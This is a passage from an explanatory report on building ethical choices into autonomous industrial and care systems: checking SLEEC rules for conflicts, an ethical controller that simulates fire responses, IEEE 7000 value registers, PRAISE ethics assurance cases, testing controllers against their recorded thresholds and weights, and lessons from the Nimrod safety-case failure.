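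The second repair shortens the period for which the robot respects a refusal, even when there is no fire, and no consistency checker would detect this drawback. Letting a smoke alarm override the refusal would have kept the 4 minutes in all other cases. Calinescu and colleagues mention such a priority when they describe the robot's run-time checks, but the revised rules do not include it. Either solution removes the original contradiction, but only people can judge which treats the user better.

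The shorter period also does not remove one clash. If the alarm sounds first and the robot waits more than a minute to call, a fall and a refusal can still block the call until the deadline has passed. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this, but the rules do not require it to. Engineers should therefore run the checker again after each repair.

### What the evaluations of SLEEC rules found

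Feng and colleagues tested their program on nine systems, including a care robot, a forest-protection system and a factory robot that works beside people. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a safety analyst, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The program then analysed each system's rules in under a minute. It found 20 conflicts, 38 gaps, 8 redundant rules and 2 cases in which the rules stopped a system from doing its job. It also gave six false warnings about gaps. Every system had at least one real gap. The factory robot's 20 rules had six gaps but no conflicts.

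Everyone who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the program's developers. The study had no comparison group using another method. Still, the problems remained after the teams had reviewed the rules by hand, which is fairly good evidence that careful people miss such problems. The program detects only some kinds of conflict, and it finds a gap only if somebody has thought to write down the behaviour to prevent.

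Software can prove that rules conflict, but someone still has to decide what the system should do. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a user at high medical risk asks a system to stop monitoring their vital signs, wants privacy, and does not consent to the system alerting anyone. No response satisfies every rule, so someone has to choose between safety and privacy. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into a form that standard logic programs can handle, likewise calls an ethical review of the entire system essential.

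De Sanctis and colleagues tested whether a robot can follow such rules while it runs. They generated 750 situations at random and simulated what the robot would sense in each. The software chose the expected response every time and took 76 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for a care robot and for many decisions in a plant, but too slow for control loops that repeat every few milliseconds. The expected responses came from the same rules, so the result shows that the software carries out the rules as written but doesn't show whether the rules are good.

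They also interviewed four experts, who disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One considered it a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The robot behaves the same way in either case. But if the law changed to permit sharing, a company that had recorded only the legal reason might delete the rule, while one that had recorded autonomy as the reason would have grounds to keep it.

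### A controller that simulates the consequences

No set of rules covers everything. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, therefore propose an "ethical controller" that uses rules where it can and simulated consequences where rules are not enough. It first classifies each combination of an event and the system's own condition, and then follows one of three strategies:

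1. If the situation is normal and poses no ethical risk, the usual safety controls apply, such as a cap on speed.
2. If the controller recognises the situation and it does pose an ethical risk, the controller applies rules that its designers set in advance, mainly for legal reasons. If the rules leave several options open, or none, it simulates the possible responses and picks the least harmful.
3. If the controller does not recognise the situation, it simulates a short list of default responses and picks the best.

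The simulations run on a digital twin, a computer model of the real installation that uses its live data. Whenever the controller chooses by simulation, it logs the data it used and how it reached the decision. Investigators can use the log to establish who was responsible. Designers can use it to write a rule for a situation the controller failed to recognise, then install that rule on every machine of the same type. Trentesaux and Karnouskos want controllers to fall back on the default responses as rarely as possible.

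The log omits whatever the controller classifies as normal. If the designers of a railway controller classified a slightly warm wheel bearing as normal, the log would omit the Salem reading, and nobody would learn from the log that setting the alarm level involved an ethical choice. Deciding which situations pose an ethical risk is therefore one of the most important judgements in the design.

### The two fire simulations

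Trentesaux and Karnouskos illustrate the controller with two invented scenarios. In the first, a fire breaks out in a tunnel on a driverless train carrying 90 passengers. The controller recognises this situation, and its rules allow three stopping places. In the second, two fires start at the same time in a plant with 37 workers. The designers had planned only for a single fire, so the controller has to choose from its default responses.

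| Fire | Response | Survivors | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop at once | 63 | 27 |
| Train | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| Train | Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Plant | Usual alarm, all doors open | 28 | 9 |
| Plant | Alarm, with advice to use the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| Plant | Alarm, with advice to use the east exit | 12 | 25 |
| Plant | Alarm, with advice to use the north exit | 21 | 16 |

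The controller stops the train at the end of the tunnel and sends the workers to the west exit. Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that designers who leave out such ethical mechanisms may cause worse outcomes. They also warn readers not to take the figures literally, because they built the simulations to illustrate the idea, not to model fires realistically.

The comparison in the train example makes the controller look better than it should, because the alternative is stopping at once, the literal reading of a rule to stop in case of fire. Trentesaux and Karnouskos point out that human drivers can choose where to stop, and should avoid tunnels and high bridges. A fixed rule to continue to the end of the tunnel would also have led to 6 casualties, with no simulation on board, and designers could have found that rule by running the same simulations in an office. Live simulation is worth having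 when the best response depends on details that vary from fire to fire, such as how far the train is from the exit and which coach is burning, but a single simulated train fire cannot show how often that happens.

### The value judgements inside the simulation

The controller ranks its options by the number of casualties. This count leaves out firefighters and anyone on another train in the tunnel, and it doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Trentesaux and Karnouskos accept that more complex cases would need a broader measure, and that cultures may disagree about what it should include.

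The injury model counts anyone exposed to a temperature above a certain threshold as dead and everyone else as saved. The controller would therefore choose an option with 6 deaths and 40 severe burns over one with 7 deaths and no burns. Smoke affects the count only through temperature, although passengers in the tunnel may choke, according to the paper. Including smoke would probably make stopping at once look even worse. It could also reverse the order of the other two options, because passengers who get out at the tunnel's mouth may still be standing in smoke, while those who travel another 300 metres breathe the air in the burning train for longer.

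This matters because the two best options for the train differ by only one death. Each figure is a single total, but if every passenger had an independent 7 per cent chance of dying, the total would typically vary by two or three between runs. The real variation would probably be larger, because deaths in a fire tend to come in groups. Even if the simulation contains no randomness, a slightly faster fire or slower passengers might change the result by one. The controller should treat 6 and 7 as a tie and choose on other grounds, such as which option is less disastrous if the fire model is wrong. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 27 and 6, but a bad fire model could.

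The difference between 9 and 5 in the plant is also less certain than it looks, since each total could easily vary by two or three. The simulation also assumes that all the workers follow the advice. Real workers may go back for a friend or distrust a loudspeaker that tells them to walk away from the nearest door. Those who ignore the advice might block those who follow it, and the result could then be worse than if everyone had chosen for themselves.

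Wrong advice is more dangerous still. Trentesaux and Karnouskos mention that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to misdirect people. Suppose that the advice is wrong with probability *q*, and that a wrong answer sends everyone to the east exit. The expected number of casualties is then

$$5(1-q) + 25q = 5 + 20q$$

This is below the 9 casualties expected with the usual alarm only if *q* is below 20 per cent, so even on the simulation's own figures, the controller's advice is worth giving only if it is right more than four times out of five. One mistake affects all 37 workers, just as the lock-out affected a whole fleet of Siemens trains.

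Choosing which options to list is also a value judgement. Every default response either sends all the workers to the same exit or leaves them all to find their own way. The controller has each worker's location, so it could in principle advise different people to use different exits, but this is not on the list. Tracking workers puts their privacy at some risk, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos call it a paradox that a system may have to monitor people closely to treat them ethically.

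### A death from following advice

Five workers die when the controller sends everyone west, compared with nine under the usual alarm, but the five are not necessarily among the nine. A worker beside a safe door on the east side, who would have walked out under the usual alarm, might die because the controller sent them across the building. The published totals do not identify the dead, so the controller's advice could have killed between zero and five people who would otherwise have lived.

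One view is that this makes no moral difference. The designers also chose the usual alarm, and they knew or could have known that some workers would pick the wrong door. If the advice saves four lives on balance, a company that switches it off also bears some moral responsibility.

The opposing view is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Trentesaux and Karnouskos write that under the usual alarm, the responsibility for getting out passes to the workers. A worker who follows advice sets aside their own judgement because the company has asked them to, so if the advice is wrong, the company has led them into the fire.

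Both views have some merit, but the second does not justify withholding good advice. Workers who don't know where they will be when a fire starts have a reason to want the advice, because it would reduce their chance of dying in such a fire from 9 in 37 to 5 in 37. That reason does not apply to someone who always works beside the east door, whose risk might rise. A company that gives advice should therefore have stronger evidence for it than it would need for an ordinary alarm, and should check the effect on each workstation as well as the total effect. It should also explain the system to workers before any fire, so that they know what they are relying on.

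### Negotiation while the system runs

Designers still set the ethical controller's aim, which is to minimise casualties. Autili and colleagues would leave some aims open. They argue that designers cannot settle every preference in advance because of ethical uncertainty, and that some conflicts appear only once a system is in use. They therefore propose that a system such as their monitoring drone negotiate the balance between collecting data, protecting wildlife and respecting privacy while it runs, within the limits set by law and safety rules.

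Designers would then write what the paper calls "ethical meta-requirements". An ordinary requirement specifies what the system does, such as which district loses power first. A meta-requirement specifies how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces people's preferences. For a grid controller, an invented set might be:

- Each autumn, the company asks every district which hours without power would be hardest to bear.
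- The controller may never cut off a hospital, whatever the districts agree.
- If two districts object to the same time slot, they take turns.

Autili and colleagues report that existing automated negotiation deals mostly with prices and the allocation of resources. Wildlife and privacy have no common price, and some of the people affected may be unable or unwilling to take part. A system that learns from feedback can also be manipulated, for example if one well-organised group sends most of the complaints. Autili and colleagues acknowledge these problems and state that they propose no concrete solution. They set out ten research questions, plan experiments and case studies for later, and report no trial. There is no evidence yet of how such a system would perform, even for the drone.

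### Predictability, unforeseen events and certification

Fixed rules are the easiest to predict. Workers can read them beforehand and know what the machine will do if they refuse help or open a gate. With the ethical controller, two similar fires may lead to different responses, and a passenger cannot know in advance where the train will stop. A negotiated arrangement could be as predictable as a fixed rule if the parties settle it before an emergency and publish it. But if it keeps changing in the background, the people affected may not know which terms apply.

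Fixed rules may contain nothing useful for an unforeseen event. The ethical controller's main attraction is that it can at least try something. But it relies most on its simulator in situations its designers did not foresee, where they are least likely to have tested it. The plant's simulator could handle two fires because it already modelled one, but it would not help with a chlorine leak if nobody had modelled how the gas spreads. Negotiation can reveal that residents care about something the designers overlooked, but it cannot predict an unexpected failure.

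The time available for a decision also matters. If the simulations took ten seconds, a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about 280 metres, almost the whole distance between the two best stopping places, while the controller compared them. The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe in about 22 seconds, which was too little time for anyone to negotiate. Negotiation is better suited to slower decisions, such as the order in which districts will lose power next winter. The system can then apply the agreed order as a fixed rule.

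Certification also favours rules. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition for verifying a system, but recognises that what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as a requirement. Once the rules exist, software can check a design against them. In an example by Calinescu and colleagues, engineers had designed the home robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software produced a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help too late.

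Trentesaux and Karnouskos see it as a challenge to guarantee that a system like theirs behaves deterministically and to certify the parts that make ethical decisions. It helps that their controller can choose only from a short list of responses, so an assessor can ask whether each one would be defensible even if the simulator had picked it by mistake. Advice to use the east exit, with 25 casualties, might fail that test. Negotiation is harder to assess because its results are open-ended, and the assessor would have to judge both the procedure and the limits around it. *A Vision of Applied Ethics in Industrial Cyber-Physical Sytems* adds that systems are harder to validate when their knowledge keeps evolving. A further problem is how a regulator could accept a system that changes after approval.

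The designs can also be combined. The ethical controller already contains rules, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest using formal methods to ensure that at least one rule covers every situation the controller recognises, which is close to what SLEEC checkers do. De Sanctis and colleagues let staff replace a robot's rules while it is running. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) keep the rules but express them in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits conditions such as "the patient is tired", although somebody still has to decide how tired the patient must be for the rule to apply.

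For most industrial systems, the sensible starting point is fixed rules for known hazards, checked by software and improved with simulations run beforehand. A live simulation is worth adding where the best response varies and there is time to calculate it, but it needs a safe default for when the options are nearly equal. Consultation can supply preferences that neither rules nor simulations contain, and it can begin without automated negotiation.

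### Whether the value judgement has only moved

A sceptic might object that people, not the running system, still make the ethical choices in run-time designs. They make them when they design the simulator or the negotiation rules, where the choices are harder to see.

This is largely true of the ethical controller. At run time it mostly works out facts, such as where the passengers are and how the fire will probably spread. Its designers had already chosen which responses it would consider, and had decided that it would count deaths and treat burns as survival. Leaving the facts until run time is still useful, because nobody can know in advance which coach will catch fire. The objection is therefore no reason to reject the controller, but it shows that calling it "ethical" can mislead people about who made the ethical decision.

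The outcome of a negotiation depends partly on its procedure. Suppose a grid company has to choose between cutting power to district A for four hours and cutting power to A, B and C for an hour and a half each. If the districts decide by majority vote, B and C will choose the first plan. If any district can veto a cut of more than two hours, A will block that plan and the second will go ahead. The districts want the same things in both cases, and only the procedure has changed. Autili and colleagues accept this point, and say that decisions about who takes part, what information they receive and which protocol they use are themselves ethically relevant.

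Even so, choosing a procedure is different from choosing a result. An election law contains value judgements but does not settle who wins. Under the veto rule, district A could still agree to a four-hour cut on a mild night in return for protection during a frost, an arrangement the designers might never have thought of. This benefit depends on the residents of A having a say. If only the company and the two larger districts negotiate, A's residents appear to have consented to a decision they never accepted.

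The objection is strongest where a value judgement looks like a fact. A simulator needs a walking speed for the passengers, and an engineer may take it from a study of healthy adults. If using the speed of someone with a walking frame instead changes where the train stops, the walking speed belongs in the value register with the weights and thresholds.

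## Recording the choices and testing the record

A value register contains one entry for each embedded ethical choice, such as a weight, a trip threshold or the walking speed in a simulator. An ethics assurance case is a larger document that sets out the evidence and argument that the whole system is ethically acceptable. A company can keep a register without writing an assurance case, but writing a case without a register risks overlooking choices that nobody wrote down. Either document can also be wrong about the system that engineers built, so somebody has to test the document against that system.

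### The value register in IEEE 7000

The term comes from IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. IEEE, an engineering association, published it in September 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it a year later. Use of the standard is voluntary, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how the register works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The register traces each value through a numbered chain, which a gas plant might fill in like this:

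1. The core value is the safety of people on site.
2. A value quality is a concrete form that the value takes in this setting. Here, the plant shuts down promptly when gas escapes.
3. An ethical value requirement is something the organisation or its equipment must do, preferably with a figure that someone can test. Here, the plant trips when the estimated probability of a leak reaches 1 per cent.
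4. A threat is something that could defeat the requirement, such as gas detectors that lose sensitivity with age.
5. A control is a system requirement that counters the threat. Here, technicians test every detector each month.

Anyone who later wants to cancel the monthly test can follow the numbers back and see which value depends on it. Some requirements concern people instead of equipment. For Siemens's trains, one such requirement might have been to keep enough technicians on call to restart a whole fleet.

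The project team and representatives of the people affected find the values by answering three questions from moral philosophy: what good and harm the system would do if it were widely used, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of the team's own principles it would put at risk. In a plant, they might answer the question about character by noting that operators could stop checking the instruments because the controller is usually right.

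Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values. In one exercise, students studied a system that tracked elderly customers in a fashion shop. Those who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, who had not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and found that the customers cared most about getting help. The exercise was small, but it is a reason to talk to the people at risk before consulting a list of hazards such as BS 8611.

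The standard is less helpful on how to balance values. Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by importance, and Spiekermann and Winkler stress that the method does not treat them as trade-offs. But knowing that safety matters more than output doesn't tell an engineer what weight to enter in a controller. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec quotes a statement in IEEE 7000 that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply ethical values. The register for an industrial controller therefore has to include the actual weight or threshold and what it implies.

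The evidence for the method comes mostly from case studies by Spiekermann's own group. In three of them, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform might harm a value and 63 ways it might promote one. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detects ten times as many value harms as ordinary development. These counts don't measure the quality of the lists or show that the finished systems treated anyone better. The case studies also examined information systems rather than industrial plants.

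Two of the reported difficulties in applying the standard would probably be worse in a plant. Managers at a telemedicine company were reluctant to change direction once they had fixed the purpose of the business, and a plant's purpose is usually fixed long before anyone chooses a controller. The standard also depends on suppliers giving access to their systems, which a company that buys a packaged controller may not get. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) rates the standard's coverage of deployment and monitoring as only partial. An entry for a plant should therefore name an owner, a test and the events that would reopen the choice.

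### A complete entry for the gas-leak trip

The entry below is invented. It uses the earlier example of a gas plant where a needless shutdown costs £200,000 and an unstopped leak has a 20 per cent chance of killing the ten people nearby.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Shut down the plant when the estimated probability of a leak reaches 1% |
| Alternatives rejected | **10%** (supplier's default): annual risk of death of 1 in 400 for each worker. **4%**: costs and benefits only break even, and the law requires more. **1.4%**: just meets the ALARP test for workers, but leaves no margin if the estimates are too low. **0.4%**: extra stops would cost about £14 million per death prevented |
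| Who bears a needless stop | The company loses £200,000. The restart crew faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death. Contractors used to lose a day's pay, which the company now covers |
| Who bears a missed leak | The 20 workers, including 6 contractors, who take turns near the unit. Modelling shows that the gas cannot reach any homes |
| Reason | Meets the ALARP test for workers even if the true probability is 40% higher than the estimate |
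| Consulted | Operators from every shift, safety representatives, all 6 contractors |
| Objection | A safety representative asked for 0.4% because contractors cannot choose when they work near the unit. The company kept 1% and agreed to review how often doubtful readings occur |
| Owner | Owen Pryce, process safety engineer |
| Approver | Ruth Calder, site director, 9 March 2026 |
| Test | Replay 200 cases rated between 0.5% and 2% in every operating mode. The plant must trip at 1% and above, and not below. Then check 10,000 simulated cases rated at about 1%. No more than 120 may be real leaks |
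| Reopen if | Two readings between 0.4% and 1% occur within a year; someone builds homes or offices within reach of the gas; the supplier changes the software; or anyone is hurt during a restart |

The figure of £14 million per death prevented comes from an estimate that readings between 0.4 and 1 per cent occur about once in ten years and average 0.7 per cent. Stopping for each of them would cost just under £20,000 a year and prevent 0.1 × 0.007 × 2 = 0.0014 deaths a year. The £14 million is about six times the £2.4 million benchmark for a death at work, while HSE's inspectors start from a disproportion factor of at most 3 for workers.

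The same estimate is the reason the entry reopens after two such readings in a year. If the readings occur once every ten years, each of the 20 workers has an annual risk of death of about 1 in 14,000. If they occurred once a year, the risk would be about 1 in 1,400, which is uncomfortably close to HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

The rejected alternatives are worth recording. An engineer tired of false alarms will eventually suggest raising the threshold to 4 per cent, and can see from the entry that the company has already considered it. The entry also keeps the safety representative's objection, which would be easy to leave out once the decision had gone against it.

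### The PRAISE pattern, step by step

A register shows whether each choice has a reason, but the choices may still be unfair in combination. An ethics assurance case covers their combined effect. For example, the same six contractors might be near the gas unit, clean the vessel that the controller lets run hottest, and live in the district that loses power first.

Safety engineers developed the method. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method from safety to ethics. They call their template PRAISE, for "principles-based ethics assurance". Like many safety cases, the template starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

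The main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. They take this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines people looking for terms that others looking for such terms could not reject. The company must therefore take seriously an objection from a neighbour who bears a danger and gets nothing in return, though a neighbour's mere dislike of the plant isn't enough to block the decision.

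Four principles support the claim, and transparency supports all four. The right-hand column applies them to the gas-leak trip.

| Principle | What the company has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Identified groups benefit; how likely and how important each benefit is; someone checks that it lasts | Trials of how many leaks the trip catches, interviews with workers, yearly reviews |
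| Non-maleficence | The company has found the hazards, judged their likelihood and severity, and will keep controlling them | Hazard studies, detector tests, near-miss records |
| Respect for human autonomy | The system does not manipulate or deceive the people close to it, responds to things they consider relevant, and lets them consent and intervene | Interviews with operators and contractors, timed drills in which someone stops the plant |
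| Justice | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Tables from the three rows above, and a record of discussions with the groups affected |
| Transparency | People can get enough true, relevant and clear information to check the other claims | Change logs, records of training data, explanations of individual trips |

The work on benefits, harms and autonomy each produces a table, which Porter and colleagues call a matrix, that lists the groups affected and what the system does to them. The argument about justice then uses all three tables in three steps:

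1. The company looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, a group that bears risk and benefits very little must get compensation, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the company can't remove such a combination, it should not use the system.
2. It checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities.
3. A team from several disciplines discusses the remaining distribution with the people affected or their representatives. They go back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the design until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

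Before the company agreed to cover their lost pay, the gas plant's contractors were in danger from every missed leak and lost a day's wages at every needless stop. The table of harms from the first step would have shown both harms, while the register entry for the threshold might have included only the danger.

Porter and colleagues recognise that the company and other powerful parties might dominate the discussion, so they recommend proper representation of the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose. They leave open how to measure non-physical harms, what makes a limit on autonomy "undue", and how far the list of affected people should extend, for example to miners who supply the raw materials or to future generations. In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) discuss the related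 problem that safety, air quality and mental harm have no common unit. PRAISE deals with this through discussion, so it can justify a decision about who should get compensation more easily than it can justify a particular weight.

### Menon and Alexander's safety-case approach

Menon and Alexander begin *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* by noting that, under British safety law, several designs can all reduce the total risk as low as reasonably practicable and still distribute it differently. For example, more sensitive object detection makes a driverless car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake unnecessarily. Companies have had no standard place to record why they chose one distribution over another.

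Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which is a policy on which risks to reduce first. One gives priority to the most likely accidents, another to the most catastrophic, and others to particular groups or to immediate harm. Two of the profiles are about fairness, and they can lead to different designs. Suppose the annual risk of death is 4 in 100,000 for operators and 8 in 100,000 for an equally large group of contractors. The company can afford to reduce these risks by a total of 4 in 100,000, split between the groups in any way. Under "fairness in improvement", each group's risk falls by 2, leaving operators at 2 and contractors at 6. Under "fairness in outcome", the whole reduction goes to the contractors, leaving both groups at 4. If an engineer records only that the design is "fair", readers cannot tell which of these the company chose.

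The assurance case then has five main claims:

- The developers followed professional ethics.
- They specified the ethical policy adequately, and it fits the legal, social and ethical norms where the system will operate.
- They translated the policy into risk profiles and design requirements without losing its intent.
- The finished system meets those requirements.
- They look for new behaviour that conflicts with the policy, including behaviour that the system learns later, and deal with it.

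Menon and Alexander's approach differs from PRAISE mainly in where the ethical standard comes from. PRAISE requires that the people affected have no reasonable objection. Menon and Alexander let the developer choose the policy, within human rights law and local norms, and focus on whether the design carries it out. They also ask developers to record selfish motives, such as wanting fewer minor collisions to protect their reputation, so that readers can accept the cautious driving while disapproving of the reason. This honesty is useful, but a company could still write a valid case for a policy that treats contractors badly if it could argue that the policy was normal in the industry.

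Menon and Alexander's approach is probably easier to adopt for a plant that already has a safety case, because its claims refer directly to evidence in the safety case. The company could then add the justice steps from PRAISE to test whether the policy itself is acceptable.

### What the trials show

The University of York's page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* lists one evaluation of the method, which researchers developed at the university. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora, an automated system that phones patients, for example after cataract surgery, and decides who needs to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora at the time. Researchers from York and staff of Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, worked through the argument in four workshops.

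Their most interesting finding was that individual clinicians had little say in whether to use Dora, might see only the difficult cases, and could take the blame for its mistakes. By contrast, the team had good evidence of benefits to patients and hospitals, and had dealt with most of the risks to them. There was also a trade-off between control and efficiency. Dora can call 80 patients at once, and a clinician who could step into every call would remove much of that advantage. Plant operators who supervise many automatic loops are in a similar position.

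Porter and colleagues had said in advance that the template would succeed if it was practicable to fill in, found issues that other methods miss, and led to concrete changes that made the system fairer. The Dora trial is fairly good evidence that it is practicable to fill in. Kaas and colleagues believe that it also raised issues they might have overlooked, but they did not compare it with another method. They suggested changes, such as letting patients choose a human caller, but did not report whether anyone made them. These were interim results, and the people with most reason to object had not yet had a chance to, because patients, frontline clinicians and regulators were due to join later workshops. The team also left out environmental damage to keep the work manageable, but an assessment of an industrial plant would have to include it.

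Menon and Alexander leave a working case study to future work. McDermid and colleagues use an invented city's transport system as their example. Among other proposals, *E-LENS* (2025) connects assurance cases to users' ethical requirements, and *Fair by design* (2024) concentrates on a single principle, fairness. None of these is a trial on an industrial controller, so a plant that writes an ethics assurance case today would be among the first to find out how well the method works on one.

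### Replaying cases near the boundary

A well-argued record can still describe a different system from the one in service. The simplest check is to feed recorded or simulated cases to the controller and compare what it does with the entry. Most cases reveal very little, because any sensible setting would ignore an estimate of 0.01 per cent and trip at 60 per cent. The reviewer should concentrate on cases just above and below the recorded threshold and repeat them in each operating mode. For the gas plant, the results might be:

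| Operating mode | Estimate at which the plant trips |
|---|---|
| Normal running | 1% |
| One detector out of service | 1% |
| Start-up | 3% |
| Within an hour of another trip | 5% |

The register is accurate for normal running, but it omits two further choices. There may be a good reason for them, such as sensors that give false readings while the plant warms up. But a 3 per cent threshold means that the company won't stop the plant during start-up even when stopping would cost only about £3.2 million per expected death prevented. With a disproportion factor of 3, it should be willing to pay up to £7.3 million. Start-up needs its own entry, and probably a lower threshold.

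Replaying these cases tests what the controller does with its estimate, but not whether the estimate is right. The entry therefore also requires 10,000 simulated cases in which the controller puts the chance of a leak at about 1 per cent. About 100 of them will be leaks if the controller is accurate, and about 140 if the true rate is 1.4 per cent, which would use up the whole safety margin. The test allows at most 120 leaks, so a controller that inaccurate would pass only about one time in twenty. A few dozen cases would be too few to distinguish the two rates, and the cases have to be simulated because the plant will not produce thousands of doubtful readings in its lifetime.

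Engineers decide how often leaks occur in a simulation, and the wrong rate can distort the test. If the simulator produces leaks twice as often as the real plant does, about twice as many of the cases rated at 1 per cent will be leaks, and an accurate controller will fail. If leaks are too rare in the simulator, a dangerous controller may pass. The assumed leak rate and its source therefore belong in the register too.

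### Inferring a weight from decisions

A weight has no single trip point, but a reviewer can work out roughly what it is from the trade-offs that a controller accepts and refuses. Suppose a controller accepts 1 kg more emissions to save 30 tonnes of steam, but refuses when the saving is 10 tonnes. Let *w* be the number of tonnes of steam that it treats as equal to 1 kg of emissions. Accepting the larger saving means that *w* is below 30, and refusing the smaller one means that *w* is above 10:

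$$10 < w < 30$$

If the weight recorded in the register is 20, the decisions are consistent with it. With a weight of 5, the controller should have accepted both offers, and with a weight of 50, it should have refused both, so in either case the record does not match the system.

The reviewer can narrow the range by testing a saving in the middle. If the controller refuses 20 tonnes, *w* is between 20 and 30, and the next test is 25. Each test halves the range, so five tests reduce it from 20 tonnes to less than 1.

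The register should also state whether the company meant to fix the weight in pounds or in tonnes of steam. At £25 a tonne for steam, the original range is equivalent to £250 to £750 per kg of emissions. A weight fixed at £500 per kg is worth 20 tonnes of steam at that price, but only 10 tonnes if the price doubles. The controller would then allow more emissions for the same saving in steam, although nobody had changed a setting.

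This method works without access to the objective function. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where the reward function is not public, a reviewer with a simulator and a copy of the trained agents could estimate how they weigh hydrogen sulphide against steam. For learned controllers, the estimated weight may differ from the one in the reward, even if the supplier reported it truthfully, because training is imperfect and the discount factor also affects decisions. The estimated weight matters more to the plant's neighbours, because the air they breathe depends on how the controller behaves.

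Several things can make the inference go wrong:

- **A third aim may have influenced the decision.** If the option that saved 30 tonnes also spared a pump 4 hours of wear, and the controller values each of those hours at 5 tonnes of steam, the decision shows only that *w* is below 50.
- **A refusal may come from a hard limit.** The reviewer can test this by offering an absurdly large saving. A controller that refuses 1,000 tonnes is probably obeying a limit.
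- **The controller may have predicted the outcome wrongly.** If it expected to save only 10 tonnes and actually would have saved 30, its refusal reflects a bad forecast. The reviewer should use the savings it predicted, where the log contains them.
- **The weight may vary.** If the controller uses a squared penalty, the reviewer should repeat the test at several levels of emissions.

Sometimes no single weight fits all of a controller's decisions. It might accept a kilogram of emissions to save 12 tonnes on Monday, then refuse the same emissions to save 25 tonnes on Tuesday. Either the controller is inconsistent or it is responding to something the reviewer has missed. Both are possible in a learned controller, and repeating the two cases with one input changed at a time may show which explanation is right.

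When the controller's behaviour doesn't match the register, the person who approved the recorded balance has to decide whether to change the controller or accept the new balance and record a new reason and date. Changing only the number would leave the register describing what the controller does, without the approver's agreement.

### One-sided arguments and paperwork

People who write an assurance case know in advance what it has to conclude. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this encourages confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In hazard analysis, engineers do the opposite and look for ways the system could hurt someone. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

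In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

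Ethics assurance cases are probably more exposed to this than safety cases. A false claim that contractors have no reasonable objection may go unchallenged for years, especially if nobody asks them, whereas a fire eventually exposes a false claim about a fuel pipe. McDermid and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge part of the problem when they call the use of safety cases "well-established, if not always well-practised".

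Haddon-Cave recommended making the documents shorter and easier to understand, having the people who run the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind the writers to look for danger. For the same reason, a company might call its document a record of ethical risks and objections instead of an ethics assurance case.

Another remedy is to record the arguments against each claim. In eliminative argumentation, developed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, the writers list reasons to doubt a claim and gain confidence in it only as they eliminate them. For the gas-leak trip, one doubt might be that wind can carry gas away from the detectors. Tests in different winds could eliminate that doubt. If the company has not run those tests, the doubt stays in the record, where a reader can see it.

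The third common proposal is independent challenge. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) argue that employees assigned to attack an assurance case, and outside auditors, can expose weak arguments and missing evidence. They present this as a general advantage of assurance cases, not as an experimental result. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the safety case without properly reading or checking BAE Systems' work. As well as formal independence, a challenger needs time, access to the system and some reason to look for faults.

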